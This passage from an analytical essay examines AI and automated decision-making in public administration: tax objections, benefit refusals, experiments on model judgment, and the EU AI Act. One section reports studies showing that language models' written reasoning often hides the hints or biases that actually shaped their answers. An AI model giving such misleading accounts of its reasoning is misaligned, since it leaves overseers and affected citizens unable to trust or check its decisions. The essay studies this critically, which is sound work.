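| People should be heard by a person | No | Perhaps nothing |
| The law forbids a machine to decide a challenge | No | A change in the law |

### Reading an objection

Some Dutch municipalities already have a language model read objections. Municipalities value every property for tax purposes, and owners can object if they think the value is too high. Heusden uses a tool that sends their e-mails to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. According to *AiBezwaar*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the tool identifies the owner, the property, the grounds of the objection and whether the owner wants a hearing. It then opens a case and suggests a reply. If it cannot find all the details it needs, a member of staff fills them in.

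The municipality uses GPT-4o, which can read almost any letter, to check the objection against a list of possible grounds. A second algorithm, written by the supplier PinkRoccade, then searches a database of old replies for the one that best fits each matching ground.

Suppose an owner writes that his foundations have cracked since a neighbour dug a cellar. If the list includes poor maintenance but not foundations, the model may choose maintenance, and the tool may suggest an old reply saying that the valuer has already allowed for it. A near match is more dangerous than no match, because an objection without a recognisable ground should go to a member of staff. The official can still write a better reply if he reads the e-mail and not just the label. His text then joins the database and may help the next owner with cracked foundations, but a careless reply would be stored and reused in the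 same way.

In Heusden, an official must mark each objection as founded or unfounded before it can be closed, and the tool cannot fill in that field. The municipality of Aa en Hunze uses the same tool under the same rule, according to the Algorithm Register's *AiBezwaar (Taxation)*. Neither municipality's register entry gives figures on how often the model misses a ground for objection, and both leave the impact assessment field empty. The entries are evidence that authorities trust a model to read objections, but they don't show whether it does so well.

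Amsterdam planned a pilot in which AI would transcribe and summarise objections. Gemeente.nu's *Pilots met generatieve AI leveren inzichten op voor alle gemeenten* says the city hoped this would give its lawyers more time for personal contact with the people objecting. A summary is better than a set of labels for an unusual case because it can include a fact that no label covers. But it can also leave out the date Liis came home from hospital, and an official who reads only the summary will not notice.

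The Waarderingskamer, the national supervisor of property valuations, recommends similar uses in its *AI handreiking voor de WOZ-uitvoering* (2026), including sorting objections into categories and looking up relevant case law. Under this guidance, a person remains responsible for every decision with legal effect.

People who object use language models too. Berendsen (2026), in *Bezwaar maken met AI*, had ten people use ChatGPT to write an objection to a social assistance decision. ChatGPT helped them get started and gave the letters a recognisable structure, but it made legal errors that an ordinary person could not see. An authority will therefore receive more letters that look like a lawyer's work but leave out the fact that would have helped. A plain sentence about the hospital would help Liis more than a page on proportionality.

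### Weighing a rule against the circumstances

Recognising from an objection that Liis was in hospital is easier than deciding how that fact should affect the decision. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) provides the best evidence on the second task. It compared three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments, which covered about 50,000 decisions on short invented cases where a legal rule conflicted with justice in the individual case.

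The human participants balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected people but made little difference to the models. The models became somewhat less rigid when told to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict a judge's decision, but they remained far more rigid than the humans.

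If this carries over to late tax, the outcome of Liis's case would depend on the wording of the model's instructions. A model told to apply the guidelines would charge her €48, and one told to be fair would waive the interest. But the law requires an official to take both the guideline and the reason for departing from it seriously. A model that returned to rule 4 after reading her letter would produce a better-worded decision but repeat the failure to exercise discretion.

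An earlier experiment, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided. It varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, whereas sympathy had swayed the judges at the margins. Judges perhaps ought to ignore how sympathetic a defendant seems, so this result doesn't clearly count against the model. The law does require the tax board to consider Liis's illness as a relevant circumstance, and the experiment did not test whether a model would ignore a circumstance of that kind.

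*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports another comparison that Posner described in an April 2026 lecture. In a complicated case about which jurisdiction's law applied, human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and correctly. This suggests that a model might handle objections to bound decisions quite well. If the only question is whether an exemption covers a converted barn, the law requires something close to rigid rule-following.

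Some evidence also suggests that models can look beyond the wording of a rule. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) uses cases such as a ban on shoes in a flat, meant to keep the floor clean. Someone who walks in wearing brand-new shoes breaks the text of the rule but not its purpose. The study reports that language models grasp how people apply such rules, though a model's answers varied less than those of a comparable group of people. A model may therefore recognise that a rule fits a case badly and still follow it when its instructions mention the law.

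All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Later models may balance law and fairness better, so GPT-4o's rigidity does not justify a permanent rule. An authority that wants to use a newer model would have to repeat the test with its own guidelines and a few hundred real objections.

### Treating like cases alike

Officials differ, so Liis might pay nothing in one office and €48 in another. Models seem to improve on this. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences chosen by several language models with those chosen by judges, using the judges' average as the benchmark. Every model stayed closer to that average than the judges did.

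But an average is a doubtful benchmark for discretion. If half the officials would waive Liis's interest and half would charge it in full, the average is €24. A model that always answered €24 would be closer to the average than any of the officials, even though none of them would choose that amount.

Consistency also depends on keeping the same model. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether a business should break a contract to take a more profitable opportunity if it could fully compensate the other side. In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were each very consistent but disagreed with each other. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9 per cent of cases.

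An authority that changed its supplier in July could therefore treat June's objections differently from August's, even if the law and the guidelines stayed the same. Two municipalities with different suppliers could differ just as much. The Waarderingskamer advises Dutch authorities to keep a record of which model and version they used. With that record, someone could at least find out why two similar owners received different answers.

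Even a single model may react to differences that should not matter. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes experiments by a doctoral student, who argues from them that language models are less stable in interpreting legal texts than many people assume. This is a serious problem for objections, because people describe the same illness in different words. Before using a model on Liis's letter, the tax board should have it decide twenty rewordings of the letter, some of them clumsy, and check whether the amount changes.

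### Drafting the ruling

In Poland, researchers gave several models the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Its cases resemble administrative challenges because a firm is usually contesting what a public body has done. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that the models got 72 per cent of the facts right on average, but less than 40 per cent of the legal reasoning. Judges who marked the answers found serious errors of logic and procedure, and said that one draft looked legitimate until it was read carefully.

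The averages include some weak models, so the best one may have done considerably better. The study also found that another language model graded the answers very differently from the judges, so an authority could not simply have one model check another's drafts.

*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) found nearly the opposite. Respondents rated court judgments drafted by chatbots above those drafted by human experts on several points. Even Llama 2, which did slightly worse than the other chatbots, scored higher than the human experts on comprehensiveness and accuracy. Respondents were especially likely to mistake Claude 3's drafts for human work.

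The Indian chatbots were older, so progress in AI cannot explain the difference. The tasks differed, and what the readers were looking for probably matters too. A complete, orderly draft makes a good impression, but the Polish judges were checking whether the conclusion followed from the statute. An official with thirty objections to answer in one morning is likely to read more like the Indian respondents.

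### Reasons and what produced them

Suppose a model decides that Liis must pay in full and writes that illness does not explain why she missed the due date. A court might well accept that reason. But the model may have reached that result partly because her letter was full of spelling mistakes. If so, the decision rests partly on something irrelevant that does not appear in the stated reasons.

Turpin, Michael, Perez and colleagues (2023) produced this effect on purpose in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They showed models worked multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions. Their explanations gave reasons for A based on the question itself and almost never mentioned the pattern.

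Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not mention everything that influenced the answer. Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested this at the AI company Anthropic in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question once on its own and once with a hint at an answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent.

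Later models may do better, but even at 90 per cent, nobody could tell from the text alone whether Liis's decision was among the other 10 per cent. Posner likewise said in his lecture that it was unclear whether the reasons AI judges give actually motivate their decisions.

He also pointed out that human judges have this problem. The reasons judges give in public differ from how they reach their decisions, and models learn from the public reasons. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right by almost four to one, but they said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. An official who dislikes careless letters may likewise charge Liis in full and believe that the due date decided it.

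Sales (2024) explains in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* that, in English law, an authority that had to give reasons with its decision ordinarily cannot add to them or change them once somebody has gone to court. Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, would be more flexible with automated systems, which may not be able to give reasons immediately. But he wants courts to look carefully at explanations given later, especially when the responsible official cannot explain the result himself. He suggests that if the authority cannot explain at all how its system works, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and send it back to a human.

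In one respect, a model is easier to check than an official. The tax board can have a model read Liis's letter afresh with the spelling corrected, which is impossible with an official who has already read the original. If the board runs the letter a hundred times as she wrote it and a hundred times without the mistakes, and the model charges full interest 60 times in the first batch and 35 in the second, the spelling affects its decisions. This test only detects influences that somebody thought of testing, and it shows a tendency rather than what happened in the run that decided her case, but it is still better evidence than the model's own explanation.

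A duty to give reasons lets Liis know what to argue against. For that, she needs a legally sound reason that the authority commits itself to, whoever drafted it. The duty also lets a court check that the authority did not act on an improper ground, and a model's explanation is weak evidence of that. To address this, the authority could have an official reach a view first and use the model only to put it into words. If no official takes part, the authority should at least be able to produce the results of tests like the one with the spelling mistakes.

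### What better models would leave unchanged

Even if a future model weighed Liis's illness as well as the best official and passed every test of its reasons, a law that gives the decision to a particular office-holder would still apply. Sales says an authority should first ask whether it has the legal power to decide by machine, because a power to delegate to another person does not necessarily include delegating to software. Parliaments often did not consider this question when they wrote the statute.

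Responsibility for a wrong decision is easier to settle. Sales, much like Pilving and Mikiver, suggests that courts could attribute the system's decisions to the authority that chose to use it. But he also mentions recommendations that a named official be accountable for every decision. Naming an official helps only if that person can explain the decision and change the practice that led to it.

The need for someone to be accountable is clearest when several results are lawful. Charging Liis half and charging her in full may both be defensible, so a more accurate model could not settle which is correct. Posner said that in such close calls he wanted "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". Voters and superiors can argue with the head of a tax board about how lenient the board should be towards the sick. They can also argue with her about the instructions she gave a model, but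 only if she chose them deliberately and published them.

The argument from dignity is that a hearing matters even if it does not improve the decision. Sales cites *Osborn*, a case about prisoners who wanted an oral hearing before the parole board. In that case, Lord Reed adopted the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's idea that the law should respect people as beings who can explain themselves. Another judge, Lord Hoffmann, gave a more practical reason for a fair hearing, which is to avoid the sense of injustice people otherwise feel.

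Hoffmann's version depends on how people react, which may change. Some people might prefer a program they can use at midnight, for as long as they need, to an official who cuts them off after four minutes. Sales himself thinks AI could help the state see its citizens more clearly. Waldron's idea is harder to satisfy with software because it concerns who is listening as well as how the conversation feels.

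Pilving and Mikiver propose an "administrative Turing test", under which people should not be able to tell whether the authority used AI to reach its decision. This is a good test of whether the reasons are adequate, but it would be a perverse test of dignity, since a model that passed would leave Liis believing that a person had considered her illness when nobody had.

Still, dignity cannot require a personal conversation about every €48 dispute. Most objections are letters, and most people never meet the official who answers them. The argument from dignity is strongest when the decision depends on someone's character or what they have been through, as with parole, child custody or expulsion, and it is very weak when the objection is about a wrong payment date.

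A ban on deciding challenges by machine, such as France's, applies no matter how good the model is, until parliament repeals it.

### When a model sorts the objections

An authority may want its officials to handle only the objections that need them. Suppose a tax board receives 1,000 objections, and a model sends 300 to officials and rejects the other 700 because it finds nothing new in them. If an official takes half an hour per objection, the board saves 350 hours of officials' time.

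The 700 rejections are fully automated decisions, even though those people objected and the board employs officials to deal with objections. The other 300 are semi-automated if the officials really examine them. As with ETIAS, calling the whole procedure semi-automated would hide the cases in which people asked for an official and did not get one.

If 100 of the 1,000 letters contain a relevant fact that the table leaves out, and the model spots 90 of them, no official will read what the other ten people wrote. In one respect these ten are worse off than people who stay silent, because they will reasonably think that somebody has considered their point. The errors are also hard to find afterwards. If officials check a random 100 of the 700 rejections, there is about a one-in-five chance that the sample contains none of the ten.

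Sorting is much safer if the model can only give a letter more of an official's attention, never less. Sales describes AI as a triage system that raises red flags for a person to examine. The tax board could let the model move letters about illness to the top of the pile while officials still work through all of it. Every decision would then be semi-automated, provided the officials do more than confirm the model's label. If they reject nearly everything the model has marked as hopeless, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the label may itself be the decision.

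The board might also let the model grant objections but not reject them. Those grants would be fully automated, and few taxpayers would complain. But people would soon learn which letters succeed and use chatbots to help write them. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) has some models argue a case as advocates and puts identical arguments to 20 model set-ups acting as judges. A tax board could use a similar design to test whether its model responds to the excuse or to the writing. It could attach a weak excuse and a strong one to the same late payment and have chatbots of differing ability each write up both.

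The model first has to recognise that a message is an objection. It could mistake Anu's message about her mother for a request for information, just as an official could mistake her telephone call for one, and then no official would take over her case. If the town counted only the messages its model had labelled as objections, hers would also be missing from the statistics.

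## Which decisions can be automated this way today

Pilving and Mikiver would let computers make decisions that follow clear rules, such as land-tax notices, and have people make others, such as where to build a railway or whether to have a nuclear power plant. They distinguish three groups between these extremes.

Software may make a routine decision on its own if the decision is favourable, has no bad side effects for the public and depends on facts the program can process. The person affected must still be able to ask for a human review. If a decision is moderately complex, an official must approve it after examining what the parties and other authorities have said and checking that the facts are complete. If a decision is factually or legally complex, officials should hear witnesses and talk to the parties themselves, and use software only for parts of the work, such as making a forecast.

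*Arvamus Haldusmenetluse seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnoule*, the university opinion on Estonia's second bill, criticized the bill for drawing no distinctions of this kind. The committee's version singles out discretionary decisions, but like Germany's section 35a it puts a decision on €48 of interest in the same class as a demolition order.

The three groups separate those two cases, but the interest itself is harder to place. Charging it is routine but unwelcome, so it doesn't qualify for the first group, and under a strict reading an official would have to approve every charge. At five minutes each, 40,000 late payments would take about 3,300 hours a year, or two full-time officials. Five minutes allows little more than a glance at the draft, so the tax board would be paying two people to do the rubber-stamping that Pilving and Mikiver warn against.

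### Four powers compared

It works better to ask separately how hard a decision is to write down as rules and what it could do to people. The table separates the two for four powers.

| | Benefit granted in full | Late-tax interest | Felling permit | Demolition order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people list the options in advance? | Yes | Yes, for ordinary cases | Yes, but the relevant facts depend on the site | Not reliably |
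| Is the decision adverse? | No | Yes, usually mildly | Not to the forest owner | Yes, severely |
| Does it affect others? | Rarely | No | Neighbours and wildlife | Tenants, neighbours, passers-by |
| Can the authority undo the harm? | Mostly | Yes, by a refund | No, if anything depended on the trees | No |
| Is there time to object? | There is little need | Yes, if the board asks first | Yes, if the authority publishes the application and waits | Usually, except in an emergency |
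| Who should decide? | Software, with an official on request | Software, if a statute allows it and the taxpayer raises nothing when asked | Software for ordinary sites, after publication; otherwise an official | An official |

An official should decide if nobody can list the options or if the decision could do somebody serious, irreversible harm, even when everything else looks simple. An adverse effect that a refund can repair is less of an obstacle to automation. It mainly means that the authority has to ask the person first.

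Asking first also helps the tax board in court. Pilving and Mikiver point out, citing a deportation case, that an authority making a discretionary decision can be excused for not knowing a fact if the person had a chance to mention it. A board that never asked about illness would have a weaker excuse than one that asked and got no reply. The rule is harsh on someone too ill to open the letter, so the board should not treat every unanswered letter alike.

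Whether a felling permit can be automated depends on the site. A spruce plantation far from houses and protected areas may be as routine as a benefit claim. After the Päraküla judgment, the software cannot treat a stand in the green network the same way just because the owner wants the permit. If the software's map shows no nests, either no birds nest there or nobody has looked, and the program needs a separate field to distinguish the two. Doubtful sites should go to an official, because a wrong permit can damage a habitat for several decades, while a wrong refusal usually delays the owner by a season.

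Before a demolition order, the owner may propose scaffolding, partial demolition, a sale to a buyer who will repair the house, or another solution the town hall has not considered. In an emergency the authority may skip the hearing. An official is then even more necessary, because the owner has no chance to provide information the software lacks. A town that issues ten such orders a year would save very little by automating them, but it could still use software to track deadlines or estimate the risk of collapse.

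The best time to sort decisions is when a ministry drafts the statute, since discretionary decisions in Estonia will need a special statute before they can be automated. *Estonia Is Making AI Feasibility Assessment Mandatory in Its Legislative Process* (Lehtmets, 2026) describes a rule that would make ministries consider automation or AI before they draft any new law. The government was consulting on the rule in March 2026, and it was due to take effect on 1 May. A ministry may conclude that automation is unsuitable. The explanatory memorandum deliberately leaves the method open, so the questions in the table would be a reasonable start.

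### What the authority has to build

Suppose the tax board gets its statute and writes to Liis on 1 April, before charging her anything. The board states the amount, the dates and the earlier late payment, and asks whether anything prevented her from paying on time. She has until 22 April to reply, which should be enough time to get a document from a hospital.

The board shouldn't assume that she has seen the message. If it is in her online account, the software can show whether anybody has opened it. If nobody has by 12 April, the board can send a paper letter and extend the deadline. If the letter is returned undelivered, an official can look for another way to reach her. The message could also have a button for "these facts are correct", so that the board can distinguish people who agreed from those who opened the message but didn't respond and those who never opened it.

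Liis should be able to answer in her own words, by e-mail, letter or telephone, or on the website, without having to call her answer an objection. When it arrives, the program should transfer the case to an official and be blocked from issuing the order. The software has to enforce this block, because an employee can overlook a note on the file. The block lifts only when the official has recorded a finding on Liis's answer.

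The lock can fail if the software doesn't register a reply in time. If she replies at 23:50 on 22 April and the software issues its orders at 02:00, it has to check for new messages immediately before it runs. Letters take longer, so the board should wait a few more days for the post. The simplest rule is to count any reply that arrives before the order goes out, even if it missed the deadline.

While the case is open, the board doesn't collect the €48 or deduct it from her next refund. Similarly, an authority cutting a benefit would keep paying the old rate, and trees covered by a felling permit would stay standing. Some people will object only to gain time, which hardly matters for €48. For larger sums, the authority could charge ordinary interest for the delay if the objection fails, although this may also deter people with good reasons to object.

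For every decision, the board needs to keep the version of the rules it used, the data as they stood that day, the times of the notice and any reply, and the name of any official who examined the case. The old data are easy to forget, but registers change, and without a copy the board may be unable to tell in August what the software read in April. With these records, the board can also count its fully and semi-automated decisions separately instead of giving the whole system one label.

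Finally, someone has to check after each successful objection whether the program was at fault. If it was, the board should stop using the faulty rule, correct it and search for everyone else it affected. In the earlier example of a program that ignored public holidays, one taxpayer complained and 399 others did not. Estonia's February draft ruled out reopening cases automatically, so under that text the software could find the 399 cases, but officials would have to reopen them. At five minutes each, this would take about 33 hours, which is little work for 399 refunds.

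The board also has to be able to change its own program. Pilving and Mikiver expect private companies to develop much of this software, and they warn that an expensive, complicated system may obstruct changes in the law. Such a system could also obstruct corrections to the program. If changing one threshold means a new contract and a four-month wait, the board will be tempted to grant each objection as an exception and leave the rule unchanged.

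### The Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund

The Fund pays unemployment insurance benefit, and its software both grants and refuses claims. An applicant must be registered as unemployed, must have at least 12 months of insurance in the previous 36, and must, in general, have lost the last job involuntarily. The program checks all three conditions against public registers. It has granted claims since 25 October 2019 and refused them since 14 February 2023, according to Zolkin, Chochia and Hoffmann, in *Automated Decision-Making in The EU Member State's Public Administration*. (Zolkin worked at the Fund.)

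In February 2020, before automatic refusals began, the Fund automated an average of 1,350 benefit decisions and 1,215 decisions to end a benefit each month. Together these were nearly half of all its decisions on the insurance benefit and the unemployment allowance. The figures come from Lauri Esko's *Renewal of the Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund's information system* (2020), written for Finestmedia, which developed the software. They are old and the company had an interest in them, but they show that the Fund was already automating some adverse decisions, those ending a benefit.

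A member of the Fund's board used to sign the decisions in batches, and the new system replaced that signature with an automatic digital stamp. If the board member signed batches without looking at the cases, and no other official examined them, the change made the automation more visible without removing any human review.

Zolkin and colleagues argue that these decisions leave no discretion and nothing to investigate, and that a hearing beforehand would be pointless because the applicant's opinions cannot change what the registers contain. This is fairly convincing when the applicant has eight months of insurance and knows it.

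The argument is much less convincing when a decision depends on why a job ended, because the employer enters that reason in the register. Suppose Kadri's employer records that she resigned, but she says she was dismissed. The software copies the entry correctly and refuses the benefit. The entry is one side's account of a dispute, and Kadri is the person most likely to know that it is wrong. A month of insurance can also be missing because an employer failed to register the work.

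Zolkin and colleagues rely on the procedure act's exception for decisions based on what the person has said. If Kadri wrote on her application that the firm dismissed her, a refusal based on resignation contradicts what she said. The Fund should then show her the entry and wait for her reply. Under the hearing clause in bill 866 SE, that reply would bring in an official.

If the refusal has already gone out, Kadri can file a challenge. Zolkin and colleagues also suggest that the authority's duty to give explanations covers her right to human intervention. That seems too generous, because the duty they describe concerns her procedural rights, the likely length of the procedure and the documents she must submit. An employee could explain all this without reconsidering the refusal. The challenge is therefore the more important safeguard, and Kadri needs a quick answer to it.

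Zolkin and colleagues find the Fund's decisions lawful, but they want the general procedure act to state the conditions for automation. They consider a provision that only authorises automation too vague, partly because people who claim damages from the state need to know what an automated decision is and when an authority may issue one.

### Kela in Finland

Kela, Finland's social insurance institution, publishes a list of the decisions it makes without human input. It grants child benefit and the maternity grant this way. It also grants student aid automatically, but only if the student gets what they applied for. Kela automates a decision only if it considers the issues completely indisputable.

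Kela had automated about 20 per cent of its decision-making by February 2026, according to *Clear News* (2026), a Finnish news bulletin for language learners, as copied in Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive. A new information system costing almost €600 million is supposed to raise this to about 80 per cent, starting with decisions on matters such as survivors' pensions.

The bulletin adds that the law does not allow full automation of discretionary benefits, such as social assistance. Yet Kela's list includes refusing social assistance without an official if the customer has not submitted bank statements and nothing else prevents automated processing. An official has to judge what a family needs, but Kela evidently thinks it can refuse a claim without bank statements before that judgment is needed.

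That refusal deserves more caution than Kela's description suggests, because social assistance is a last resort. Even when a statement is indisputably missing, the person may be ill, have lost access to her bank or not have understood the request. Kela also cancels certain benefits automatically when people don't answer a request for information during a review. An official should at least check whether the request reached the person before Kela refuses or cancels a benefit.

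Some entries on the list look adverse but do little harm. When Finland replaced two unemployment benefits with a new general benefit in May 2026, Kela planned to end the old payment automatically and decide on the new one at the same time. Kela's *Automaattinen lakkautusratkaisu peruspäivärahaan tai työmarkkinatukeen ja automaattinen yleistukiratkaisu siirtymäajalla* (2026) allows this only if the person returns the usual report on their unemployment and nothing prevents Kela from granting the new benefit. Someone who receives the same amount under a different name has little reason to object. Anyone who would receive less should get a warning first.

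Other terminations depend on a statement from another authority. Kela's *TE-toimiston toimittaman työvoimapoliittisen lausunnon perusteella tehtävä automaattinen lakkautuspäätös* (2024) describes a software robot that processes negative statements from employment offices. An office might report that somebody has taken full-time work for more than two weeks, and the robot then ends the benefit. If the job lasted only nine days, a Kela official who compares the decision with the statement will find no mistake. So the objection also has to reach the employment office, or the official needs a way to question the statement.

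Each automated decision includes a notice that software made it, appeal instructions, and a contact for further information. For student aid, Kela can also issue an automatic proposal, including one to recover aid from a student who earned too much. The proposal becomes final if the student doesn't ask for a review. Students can therefore make something close to an early objection, because they know the amount and can respond before it is final. But a student who has moved house may owe the money without having seen the proposal.

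### How many officials the objections need

Take an authority that issues 100,000 automated decisions a year. If people contest 2 per cent of them and each objection takes an official 90 minutes, the work comes to:

100,000 × 0.02 × 1.5 hours = 3,000 hours

At 1,600 working hours a year, that is about two full-time officials. In the rest of the table, the 90 minutes stay fixed and only the share of decisions that people contest changes.

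| Share contested | Objections | Hours | Full-time officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 7,500 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 15,000 | 9.4 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 30,000 | 18.8 |

If people contest 10 per cent of the 100,000 decisions, the authority needs nine or ten officials. This could still be cheaper than having officials make every decision, which would take 25,000 hours at 15 minutes each. Ignoring the cost of the software and the letters, automation saves staff time until people contest about 17 per cent of the decisions.

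The authority should budget for more objections than it receives now. Clear notices, a free-text box and a reminder are all meant to help people object, so a rise from 2 to 10 per cent may mean that the design is working. An authority that has hired only two officials will then be under pressure to shorten the reviews, because with 10,000 objections they would have 19 minutes for each.

Annual figures can also hide a peak. A tax board that sends all its notices in one week may receive most of its objections within a month. One official works about 133 hours a month, so finishing 3,000 hours of reviews in that month would take 22 or 23 people. The board could send its notices in batches, borrow staff from other departments or accept a longer wait. A longer wait is tolerable if the charge is suspended, but much less so if someone like Kadri is living without a benefit.

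Going by figures from 2020, the Unemployment Insurance Fund makes about 31,000 automated decisions a year. If people contested 2 per cent of them, the reviews would take roughly 920 hours, a little over half of one official's working year. At 10 per cent, the Fund would need about three officials. That seems affordable for an authority that decides whether people without work have an income, and it weakens the argument that hearings before refusals would cost too much.

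### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies only to AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out operations under rules defined solely by people. A table like the one for late tax is therefore probably outside the act, even if an authority uses it to decide 40,000 cases a year without an official.

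A system can count as AI even if it uses written rules instead of machine learning. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI exclude basic data processing that follows fixed instructions. But they include some early expert systems for medical diagnosis, because these reason from knowledge that experts have encoded. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

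s(LAW), the prototype that works out the lawful outcomes and leaves the choice to an official, may well count as AI under the AI Act because it uses logical inference. The table, which makes the choice itself, probably doesn't. Whether the act applies is thus a poor guide to how much a program decides, and an authority whose program falls outside the act still has to follow the GDPR and administrative law.

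The Estonian Fund's benefit program checks register data against three conditions. Since 2020 the Fund has also used a machine-learning model called OTT in counselling the unemployed, and OTT is much more likely than the benefit program to be an AI system. In May 2025 the Chancellor of Justice wrote to the Fund about OTT as part of a wider inquiry into AI in public services (Õiguskantsler, *Prognoosimudeli OTT kasutamine Eesti Töötukassa töös*, 2025).

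The act puts its strictest general duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes AI that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This would cover a learned model that decided unemployment benefit claims, but generally not one that set ordinary interest on late tax, issued tree-felling permits or ordered demolitions, because the list has no entry for those powers.

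The high-risk list is a poor guide to which decisions need an official, because it can include a model that only ever grants a benefit in full and may leave out one that orders somebody's house demolished. AI that performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision is excepted, unless it profiles people. A benefit office might use this exception for a model that only sorts incoming mail.

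Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and stop the system. Article 26 requires the public body using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

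Neither article requires an official to examine every decision or gives Kadri a right to have one step in. An authority could comply by having trained staff monitor the system and intervene when something looks wrong, without offering a way to object before a refusal. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role, but they still depend on the GDPR and national law to have an official reconsider the result.

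Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. As adopted in 2024, the act also gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply, or less time if the design changed significantly. A benefit office that already uses a learned model may therefore decide many claims before Article 14 applies to it.
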